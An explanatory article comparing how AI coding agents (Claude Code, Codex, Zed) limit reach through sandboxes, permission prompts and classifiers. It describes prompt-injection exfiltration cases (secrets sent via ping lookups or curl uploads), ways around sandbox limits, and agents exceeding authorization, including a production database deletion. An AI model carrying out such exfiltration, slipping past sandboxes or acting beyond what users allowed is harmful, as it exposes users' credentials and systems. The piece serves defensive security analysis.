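# Secure defaults for AI agents: sandboxing, opt-in protection and responsibility for misconfiguration

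## What an agent can reach, and what a default decides

An AI agent is an AI model with tools through which it can act, such as a command line, a set of files, a web browser or a database. An agent tool is the product that runs the model and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples, both mainly for programmers. An agent tool normally has the same permissions as the user who starts it, so what the agent can reach depends on the tool's settings and, until someone changes them, on its defaults. Some tools limit the agent from the first run. Others offer similar limits as opt-in protection, which stays off until someone turns it on. The dispute over secure defaults is about which of these approaches tool makers owe their users, and who is responsible for the damage when a setting is wrong.

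Take an ordinary job. A developer opens a terminal on her laptop, starts an agent tool in the folder of a web application and types that the login test is failing and needs fixing. The agent has to read the test and the code behind it, run the test, change a few lines and run the test again. In the simplest case all of that happens inside one folder. With the developer's own rights, though, the agent's commands can reach a good deal more:

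- The files of the project, and every other file the developer can open, including unrelated projects and private documents.
- Saved credentials. In its documentation for Claude Code (21 October 2026), Anthropic gives typical examples of what a user might want to protect: the file that holds keys for Amazon's cloud, the directory of SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry. Many projects also keep passwords in a file named .env.
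- The network, which the agent may need for downloading a library and which also lets a command send data to any address.
- Production systems, the live ones that customers use. If the laptop holds a database password or a cloud key with write access, a command can use it exactly as the developer would.

### Where the harm comes from

A user's instruction can itself create risk. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a request like "fix this bug" gives no basis for judging borderline actions. Telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions is riskier still, because it gives the user's authority to whoever wrote the file. Taken literally, a developer who adds "do whatever it takes" to the login task has authorized the agent to delete the test.

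A model can also make a mistake when the instruction was reasonable. Suppose the agent concludes that stale data is causing the failure and runs a reset command against the database whose address it found in the .env file. If that address belongs to the live database, the company loses its customer records without any attack. In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database.

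Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code that began with a prompt hidden in a code file. The prompt instructed the agent to read secrets from the .env file and pass them to ping, a command that checks whether another machine responds. Ping has to look up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the secrets to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly let ping run without approval.

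These causes matter a great deal for assigning blame, but less for protection. If an agent cannot reach a developer's database password, neither a confused model nor a hijacked one can obtain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this argument and extends it to models that pursue aims of their own. It argues that limits should be placed outside the model, at the point where it acts, and should block a forbidden action whatever its cause.

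### Asking first and limiting reach

Agent tools have two basic ways to prevent such damage. They can ask the user before carrying out an action, which is called a permission prompt, or they can run the agent's commands inside a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that limits which files, network addresses and programs those commands can reach. OpenAI describes Codex as having both, with a sandbox mode that sets what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that sets when it must stop and ask.

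A permission prompt relies on the judgment of the person reading it, who often has little information to go on. When the agent proposes to run "npm test", the developer recognizes the command and approves it. The command then runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under that name, together with the test code and every library it loads. The permission check applies to the text of the command before it starts, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox on the running process, so the sandbox's limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

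The number of prompts makes this worse. According to Wang and colleagues, a single task in Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of approval prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's work. The predictable result is approval fatigue, in which developers approve prompts without reading them.

Sandboxes have a different weakness because they don't control what an agent does inside them. An agent that can write to the project folder can also damage the files in it, or make a failing login test pass by removing the line that fails. The usual setup therefore combines a sandbox with approval prompts. Commands run freely within the boundary, and the user is asked only when a command needs to go beyond it. This sharply reduces the number of prompts, provided the boundary is in a sensible place.

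### What happens at the boundary

In Claude Code, for example, sandboxed commands can write to the working folder, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added, under the settings Anthropic documented on 21 October 2026. If the login test runs a script that tries to save a file in the developer's home directory, the operating system checks the path at the moment of writing and blocks the write. The command fails, and Claude Code passes the result back to the model, which may propose running the same command again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer then sees a prompt with the word "unsandboxed" in its title. Other modes send the request to a second model for review or deny it outright, and the mode that bypasses permission checks lets the retry run without a prompt. Users can disable retries outside the sandbox.

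An attempt to contact an unlisted address takes a longer path:

1. The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On macOS the operating system by default blocks connections other than the one to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy compares the host name in the request with an allowlist, which starts empty, and with a list of forbidden hosts.
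3. If the name is on neither list, the command waits inside the sandbox. In the ordinary case the user gets a prompt. Under a stricter setting the proxy refuses without asking.
4. Answering "Yes" opens that host for the rest of the session. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule, and the host stays open in future sessions.
5. Once a name has passed, the proxy looks up its numerical address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, among them the one from which programs on a cloud machine can fetch details about that machine.

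Programs that ignore the proxy, such as plain SSH and most database drivers, cannot connect even to a permitted host. This blocks the usual way of reaching a live database from a laptop. It also breaks any test that needs a remote database, which gives the developer a reason to loosen the sandbox.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, so keeping secrets from leaving depends mostly on the network limit. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2025, both limits are needed because a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys without the network limit, and without the file limit it could tamper with the system until it gained network access. Even with both limits, an agent could send a stolen key to a permitted site that accepts uploads, because the proxy by default checks the name of the destination and does not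 inspect encrypted contents.

OpenAI follows a similar scheme when its own staff use Codex. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Process sandbox, container and virtual machine

Claude Code's sandbox is a process sandbox, the lightest of three common types of isolation. The operating system applies rules to particular processes and, as Anthropic explains in its post on the feature, to any scripts and programs they start. The processes still run on the developer's own system. A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, which includes the developer's folders only if someone mounts them. It still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls all access to hardware and memory. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

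| Type of isolation | What the agent shares with the host | What an escape takes |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and the file system, with rules on access | A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The kernel, plus any folders someone mounts | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a careless mount |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, plus any shared folders | A flaw in the virtualization software, or a careless share |

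Anthropic's comparison of the options for Claude Code also ranks a dedicated virtual machine highest, because it has a separate kernel. The step from process sandbox to container is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because on Linux both rely on the same kernel features. Much of the practical gain comes from enclosing more of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only shell commands, while a container encloses the whole agent tool, including the parts that read and edit files directly.

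Even strong isolation does not stop an agent from using what the user puts inside the sandbox. If a developer copies her project into a virtual machine, including a .env file with the production password, and leaves the network open, the agent can still empty the live database. Anthropic similarly warns, for every method in its comparison, that an agent with any outbound connection can leak data it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can alter the code.

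### Two principles from 1975

The question of how much access a program should start with is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for shared computers, two of which apply directly to agent tools.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system starts from no access and lists the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to start from full access and list the exceptions. If a designer forgets a permission, legitimate work stops and somebody complains, but if the designer forgets a prohibition, access stays open and nobody may notice for years. Fail-safe defaults do not prevent harm from a bad entry. In the ping attack, the harmful command was among the permitted ones. Designers face a related choice when a protection cannot start, for example because a component is missing. The tool can fail closed by stopping,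 or fail open by continuing without protection.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. For the login test, that would be one folder, a test runner and perhaps a package registry.

The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also has terms for what permission prompts and sandboxes do. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A permission prompt does the same. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A sandbox is meant to do this when it lets commands read secrets but restricts their network access.

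Programs have changed since 1975. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an outsider can check the declaration against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't work for agents. An agent in effect writes new programs as it goes along, which leaves no finished program to analyze. The only statement of purpose is the user's request, so someone or something has to predict from it which permissions the agent will need.

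Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent with the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work.) The agent needs the right to open issue 745 and write in the comment box, and no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different rights. The tool could wipe the agent's working memory and derive new rights from the new request, which is secure but loses useful context. Or it could keep the memory and derive the new rights with the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written, still in it. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem.

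Choosing permissions for the failing login test is harder than for the GitLab comment, because nobody knows at the start what the fix involves. The cause may be a typing error, which needs access to one file, an outdated library, which needs the network, or a changed table, which needs a database. Permissions that are just enough to fix the typing error are useless for the table, while permissions that cover every possibility are excessive on most days. A prompt at the boundary postpones the decision until the need is visible, which probably explains much of its popularity with tool makers, but it leaves the decision to a busy person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a system may enforce its rules flawlessly and still do harm if the rules fail to capture what the user meant.

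Fail-safe defaults are easier to apply to agents than least privilege, because starting from no access does not require predicting what a task will need. It does cause interruptions and failed commands, and the tool maker's choice of default determines how many of them a new user has to put up with.

### What 21 agent systems provide

Wang and colleagues, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed the public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports of 21 agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let someone configure the agent's scope, meaning the files, tools, networks or environments it can touch. Fifteen had permission prompts, which the researchers call runtime approval, and 14 had some form of written policy. None of the 21 labeled data as trusted or untrusted, or automatically checked each action against the user's original request, though researchers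 favor both ideas. Some products do have a related kind of automatic check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews commands, and OpenAI offers a reviewer agent for Codex's approval requests.

The counts record only whether a feature exists, and the features vary a lot in strength. "Written policy" covers both rules that a separate program enforces and plain-English instruction files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which work only when the model follows them. Five of the 14 policy layers in the survey depend on the model's compliance, and a successful prompt injection can override them.

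The survey also sorts the systems by default:

- Open: the agent can do anything until the user restricts it. Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, has no sandbox at all.
- Partial: common actions go ahead and riskier ones wait for approval, as in Claude Code's ordinary mode.
- Closed: the tool denies access until someone grants it. The example is Codex, which starts with a sandbox around the project folder.
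- Tiered: different layers have different defaults. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people host themselves, denies tools at the level of the agent and allows them inside its sandbox.

The boundaries between these classes are blurry. Codex is classed as "closed" even though it can change files in the project folder from the start. The survey also classes as "open" two modes that a user has to switch on, the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI and the Auto-Run mode of the code editor Cursor. This weakens its claim that open defaults are the source of every public incident it collected, because the "open" class mixes defaults with deliberate choices and so can't show how much of the harm came from the defaults.

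Its more useful finding is that permissions in most of the systems widen during use and seldom shrink. An "always allow" click in Claude Code, a session-wide grant in Copilot CLI and an expansion dialog in Google's Gemini CLI all add to what the agent may do, and none expires when the task that prompted it ends. Wang and colleagues credit only Cursor (through its administrator policy) and OpenClaw with any real mechanism for narrowing access again, though they acknowledge elsewhere that editing Claude Code's settings can do it too. Hardly any product shows users how far the permissions have grown. A few systems avoid the problem by fixing the boundary at the start. Manus, for example, gives each session its own virtual machine in the cloud.

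For the developer with the failing test, this means that the host she approved for one library in March is still open in September, when the agent reads a poisoned code file. She will see no prompt, because she has already approved the host. How often this happens is unknown. The survey claims that people rarely tighten a boundary they have loosened, but it is based on documents rather than a study of users. Even so, because approvals persist, a closed default determines only what an agent can reach at the start.

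Three questions apply to any agent tool and to any incident involving one. The first is whether protection is available on the operating system and in the part of the product that the person uses. The second is whether it is on by default and still on after months of approvals. The third is who is responsible for the setting: the tool maker, the deployer (the organization that puts the tool to work) or the user who gives the agent its tasks. Each can cause a misconfiguration, a setting that gives the agent more access than the person responsible intended or should have allowed. A tool maker can ship a faulty rule, an administrator at the deployer can write one that is too permissive, and a user can approve a prompt that she did not understand.

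## Claude Code: a sandbox the user has to switch on

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company considered this workable because the typical user was a developer. Such a user could read shell commands and already installed packages from untrusted sources several times a week, so she could probably judge a request when it appeared.

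Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. According to Anthropic's usage data, they approved about 93% of permission prompts. In response, the company added an optional sandbox in October 2025 and auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, in March 2026. Auto mode has since become the default, but the sandbox is still off until someone turns it on.

### From permission prompts to auto mode

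Anthropic announced the sandbox on 20 October 2025 as a research preview. After the user types /sandbox, shell commands can run inside the sandbox without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The announcement also said that a hijacked Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys. That depends entirely on the network limit, because the default file limit lets commands read the keys.

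Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans, where, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version handled an action:

1. Reading and searching files went ahead without review. So did edits inside the project folder, because the user can check and undo them with version control.
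2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block. It saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It did not see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might carry a prompt injection.
3. The classifier made a quick yes-or-no decision that leaned toward blocking. If it flagged the action, it looked again and reasoned at length before deciding.
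4. After a block, Claude received the reason and looked for a safer way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, brought back the human.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By 24 November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283 on. Users who had chosen another mode keep it, and sessions still start in manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

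### What Anthropic's figures measure

The 93% approval rate does not show how often users should have said no. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user might also approve 93% of them. In August 2026 the company put the rate at 97% and added that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

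The same announcement describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a developer on her own laptop might do better. The decline over the session is still what one would expect from approval fatigue.

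The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts, but it doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or how often people allowed commands to run outside it. A sandbox with poorly chosen limits could reduce prompts just as much. The figure also comes from Anthropic's staff, who know the tool better than most customers.

Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The figure comes from a test on 52 real cases that employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), and with so few cases the standard 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted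 the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

Anthropic could have had a lower miss rate by using the quick first decision alone, which missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. But it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones in a sample of 10,000 from everyday staff use. Adding the slower review cut those false alarms to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. In a separate test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7%.

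Later results are better. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

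### The sandbox's defaults one by one

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed the following defaults on 2 June 2026. The list below also includes changes made in the 21 October version.

- The sandbox is off until someone enables it. Choosing a mode in the /sandbox panel turns it on for the current project only, so a developer who wants it everywhere must also edit her user settings. This had not changed by October, and on 19 November Anthropic still described isolation as something individual developers can opt into.
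- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. The October version keeps this fallback but no longer mentions a warning.
- Writes stay in the project folder and, by October, a few other permitted places. Even inside the project some files are off limits, such as Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access.
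- Reads cover almost the whole computer, credential files included. In October Anthropic described several ways to close this gap. Users can hide chosen credential files, block reads of personal files outside the working folders, or give commands a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real secret on its way to an approved host. All of these are optional, and there is no built-in list of files to protect.
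- No network domain is approved in advance. In auto mode the agent now names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. Its approval ends when the command does, unlike a saved answer to a prompt. If the user has bypassed permission checks altogether, every host is open unless a stricter setting blocks it.
- A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it, with approval. The October version warns that an existing permission rule can give that approval in advance. A developer who once allowed every command that starts with curl, a common program for transferring data, has therefore allowed curl to leave the sandbox as well.
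- The sandbox covers only shell commands. Besides Claude's file tools, this leaves out local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect the agent to services such as a database. Blocking a folder in the sandbox settings does not stop Claude's Read tool from opening the files in it.
- Native Windows is unsupported. Windows users need WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows, and without it their commands run unsandboxed.

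A project can also come with its own settings, which a stranger may have written. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review a change, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file before asking whether she trusted the folder. The sandbox would not have helped, because such commands run outside it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. A related weakness lasted longer, until version 2.1.285, and let a project's settings turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled them in her own settings.

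### When the sandbox cannot start

Starting without the sandbox is a choice to fail open, and it matters most on Linux. The sandbox needs no extra software on macOS, but on Linux it needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat. Ubuntu 24.04 and later also have a security policy that blocks bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception. Anyone who turns on the sandbox through the /sandbox panel can see what is missing, but a developer who enables it for all her projects and copies her settings to a new Linux laptop may work there for weeks without it.

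There is a reasonable argument for failing open. A missing package shouldn't stop anyone from working for a day, and losing the sandbox does not remove every check. Claude Code skips the permission prompt only for commands that run inside the sandbox, so without the sandbox, commands go back to the user or the classifier for approval. But users who bypass permission checks have very little protection left.

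Claude Code's sandbox is opt-in, so when it is enabled, somebody has usually decided that commands should not run without it. Failing open, which means running commands anyway when the sandbox is unavailable, overrides that decision without asking. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle also supports blocking the commands. The argument for failing open would be stronger if the sandbox were on by default, because many users would never have asked for it and would be annoyed if it locked them out.

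Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead, which it presents mainly as an option for organizations that require a sandbox. Exiting stops the whole tool, and on native Windows this happens every time. Claude Code could start normally and hold back only shell commands until the user agrees to run them unprotected. This would respect the user's original choice with much less disruption.

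### One command under three configurations

Suppose the developer with the failing login test asks Claude Code to follow the setup notes of a library she has just downloaded. The notes contain a prompt injection, and the agent proposes a curl command that would upload her Amazon cloud keys to an address she has never used.

With Claude Code as installed, the only protection is the decision whether to run the command. In June 2026, the user made that decision at a prompt. If she approved the command, or had already allowed curl commands, the upload went through with her full rights. In a new installation, the classifier now decides instead. Anthropic designed it never to approve a category of actions that includes sending secrets to an outside address, so it will probably block the command. If it wrongly approves the command, the operating system won't prevent the upload.

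If the developer turns on the sandbox and leaves everything else at its default, the command in manual mode starts without a prompt because it runs inside the sandbox. It reads the keys, but the proxy holds the upload because the address is not on the allowlist, and the developer must decide whether to allow the unfamiliar host. If she refuses, the upload fails, but Claude may then propose running the same command outside the sandbox. That normally triggers another prompt, unless her earlier rule for curl approves the retry automatically. In auto mode, the classifier makes these decisions. The sandbox makes theft harder, but approving the host or the retry still releases the keys. If the sandbox fails to start, she has only the protection of the original installation.

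In the third configuration, her employer imposes managed settings that enable the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, forbid retries outside it and deny access to the folders that hold cloud and SSH keys. The curl command starts, but the operating system refuses to let it read the file, so the keys never reach the network. This happens even if a tired developer or a mistaken classifier approves the command.

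This protection still has gaps. Claude's Read tool could open the same key file, because the sandbox's list of denied folders applies only to shell commands. A permission rule that denies reading works better, since it covers both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. Developers can also add to some of the lists in the managed settings. Anthropic lets administrators lock the lists of readable folders and network domains, but not the list of programs that run outside the sandbox.

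A more recent change may weaken the managed configuration further. Claude can write "mods", plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, and any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's release notes of 9 November 2026, mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto mode, even where managed settings forbid unsandboxed commands. Organization policy still limits the tools a mod can call. But an administrator who set up the sandbox in June and has not reviewed it since may have less protection than she thinks.

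### The February 2026 exercise

In February 2026 Anthropic tested what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the user. During a controlled internal exercise, a researcher sent an employee a message that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the data in 24 of those runs.

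The number describes a single prompt, so it isn't a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic explained that its defenses inside the model check for actions that conflict with the user's wishes, and here the user had typed the instruction herself. The company concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, through network controls that block the upload and file limits that prevent access to the credentials.

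With its default settings, the built-in sandbox provides only part of this. It would have let the command read the credentials and then, in manual mode, prompted the employee to approve the connection to the outside address. She trusted the sender enough to paste the instructions, so she might well have approved it. Stopping the attack reliably would require blocking access to the credential folders or using a network allowlist that refuses new hosts without a prompt, and someone would have to change a setting to do either.

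Auto mode came out a month after the exercise, and it is unclear whether it would stop the same prompt. The ban on sending out secrets is supposed to hold even when the user asks to send them, but a classifier has to recognize the action first. Anthropic says that any probabilistic defense has a miss rate.

### The case for leaving it off

The best reason for making the sandbox opt-in is that it breaks ordinary developer tools. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Docker, which many projects use to run their databases and test environments, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, which the popular test runner Jest uses to detect changed files. On macOS, GitHub's command-line tool and Google's cloud tool may fail to verify secure connections, and Git cannot connect over SSH. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a server already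 running on the same machine, so the developer with the login test could see a second failure unrelated to her code.

People might also respond to broken commands by turning off protection altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. If turning the sandbox on by default led more people to do this, it might make them less safe. Anthropic also can't simply turn on the sandbox for everyone, because it needs packages that may be missing on Linux and doesn't support Windows.

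Anthropic's final argument is that isolation should match the user's ability to supervise the agent, and that too much friction for experts is itself a failure. It chose a virtual machine instead for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for people who may not be able to read shell commands.

The evidence counts most against the argument from skill. Developers may be able to read a command, but the approval rates and the experiment suggest that many don't, especially after many prompts. The employee in the February exercise worked at Anthropic, and experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which is a form of supervision, but an upload of cloud keys can finish before anyone interrupts it.

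Users' settings also support the claim that permissions widen with use, which the survey by Wang and colleagues could base only on documents. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is running, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

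Missing packages are a reason to set different defaults on different operating systems, but they don't explain why the sandbox is off on a Mac, where it needs no installation. The broken tools are a more serious obstacle, though Claude Code already lets users exclude a single program from the sandbox, and a failed command can run outside it with approval. With these exceptions, a sandbox that was on by default would often lead to an extra prompt rather than a failed task. An excluded program runs with the user's full rights, but commands that work inside the sandbox would have a boundary they lack today.

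The switch to auto mode further weakens the case for making the sandbox opt-in. In August 2026 Anthropic judged manual approval unreliable enough to change the default for users who had not chosen a setting. It had a classifier approve commands instead of the user but left the sandbox off, although its own engineering post describes the classifier as one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". A new user on a Mac therefore has a classifier that can misjudge a command and no sandbox to limit the damage.

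The missing evidence is how many people would turn the sandbox off, or bypass permission checks, if it were on by default. Anthropic has published detailed figures on approvals and permission rules, but its posts on the sandbox and auto mode do not include the share of users who have the sandbox on. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Zed start with a sandbox running, despite the risk of annoying users.

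## Codex and Zed: sandboxes that are on from the first run

OpenAI's Codex runs in a terminal, in code editors and in a desktop app. On a developer's own computer, it runs the agent's commands in a process sandbox by default, unless the developer changes a setting. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, adopted the same default in August 2026. Both sandboxes restrict what a command can change and where it can send data, but they let it read almost anything.

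### What Codex allows by default

When someone starts Codex in a folder, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which records changes and makes them easy to undo. If so, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 7 June 2026, Codex recommends Auto mode, in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking. In other folders it recommends read-only mode, in which edits and commands need approval.

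Auto mode has the following limits:

- Commands can write to the project folder and to temporary directories. Inside the project, the folders .git, .codex and .agents stay read-only.
- Commands have no network access.
- Codex asks before it edits a file outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. It also asks before it uses a connected service for an action that the service labels as destructive.
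- Web searches go to an index of stored pages that OpenAI maintains. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the agent through a live web page, though OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

Codex sends these requests to the user by default. Its reviewer agent handles them only if someone selects it, and if the reviewer crashes or returns an unreadable answer, the action does not run. A new Codex user therefore starts with a sandbox and decides on these requests herself, while a new Claude Code user starts with a classifier and no sandbox.

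The limits on reading are much looser. The default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere, according to Wiesen's OpenAI engineering post, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. If the developer with the failing login test gives Codex the setup notes that contain a prompt injection, the curl command can read her Amazon keys, and only the block on network access stops the upload. Codex asks her whether to allow network access, and if she agrees, the command can upload the keys.

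Permission profiles, a newer feature, can close this gap. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, they were still in beta on 2 July 2026 and can hide every .env file in a project or deny reads everywhere except in the project and a few system folders. The developer has to write such a profile herself, and it is easy to get wrong. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an old sandbox setting, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores her profile. Before the sandbox starts on Linux and Windows, Codex searches for the files to hide, and it may need a limit on how many folders deep it searches. A .env file below that depth presumably stays readable.

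The network setting is also easy to misconfigure. Turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted access to the internet. To limit them to permitted domains, the developer must also enable Codex's network proxy, which is off by default. A developer who turns on network access so that a test can download one library may therefore give commands access to every address.

Codex's cloud version, which runs in a container on OpenAI's machines, handles secrets more strictly. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. The agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

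OpenAI has made leaving the sandbox slightly awkward. On the command line, the mode without a sandbox is called "danger-full-access". According to OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide) as of 3 September 2026, desktop app users must enable full access in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu, where they still have to select it.

### One policy on three operating systems

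On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing mechanism. If Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex does not run the command.

Linux is less uniform. Codex relies on bubblewrap, the package that Claude Code also needs, and on seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* (5 June 2026), Codex includes a helper for systems without bubblewrap. If the system prevents ordinary users from creating namespaces, the separate views of files and network that bubblewrap depends on, the helper fails and Codex shows a warning at startup. OpenAI says that Codex refuses some policies it can't enforce on Linux, but not whether ordinary commands run unprotected after the warning.

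For systems with this restriction, OpenAI suggests a command that lifts it for every program on the computer. Zed's *Sandboxing* (30 July 2026) explains that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, introduced the restriction because attackers had abused namespaces. Zed recommends an exception for bubblewrap alone, which also lets the sandbox run but keeps the restriction in place for other programs.

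Windows had no Codex sandbox at all when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or else give Codex full access. Wiesen considered three isolation features that Windows already had and rejected them all:

- AppContainer suits an app that knows in advance what it needs to access. A coding agent may call any program on the machine.
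- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. OpenAI wanted Codex to work directly with the user's project and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include the feature.
- Integrity levels would have let OpenAI mark the project folder as writable for low-trust programs. Every low-trust program on the computer could then have written to it.

OpenAI built its own sandbox instead, in two versions. Both add a Windows identity that exists only for the sandbox. Windows permits a write only if both the account running the command and an identity on the sandbox's list have the right to make it. Codex gives the new identity access to the project folder but denies it access to the protected folders inside.

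The versions differ mainly in how they block the network. The "unelevated" version needs no administrator rights. It changes settings that tools such as Git use, so their connections fail, but a program that doesn't use those settings can still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says it would not stop hostile code. The "elevated" version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic. An administrator has to approve the setup. InfoQ (2026) reported on the redesign in June.

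The separate account could also have protected the developer's private files, because by default one Windows user can't read another's profile folder. But many ordinary commands would have failed without read access to the developer's folder, so OpenAI designed Codex's setup to grant it.

If the elevated setup fails, Codex can continue with the unelevated sandbox, as OpenAI's *Windows* explained on 26 May 2026. This is between failing open and failing closed, because writes stay restricted but a hostile program can get around the network block. The elevated setup typically fails because an administrator prompt is declined or company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes, so the weaker sandbox may be common on laptops that an IT department has locked down.

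### Zed's change in August 2026

Zed added sandboxing in version 1.14.2 on 5 August 2026, according to Zed's *Releases* (2026). The sandbox covers the built-in agent's "terminal" tool, which runs commands, and its "fetch" tool, which retrieves web pages. By default, the agent's commands can't write outside the open project, change Git's internal files or reach the network, but they can read most of the computer's files.

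In its announcement, Zed argued that approving each action is tedious and loses some of the benefit of automation, while an agent with unlimited freedom can wreck the user's machine and others on the network. Since agents can't yet reliably predict what their users would want, Zed considers a sandbox the best available constraint. Zed already let users block commands by their text, but this works only if the agent cooperates. A rule against commands that begin with "git" doesn't stop an agent from running the same command from a script.

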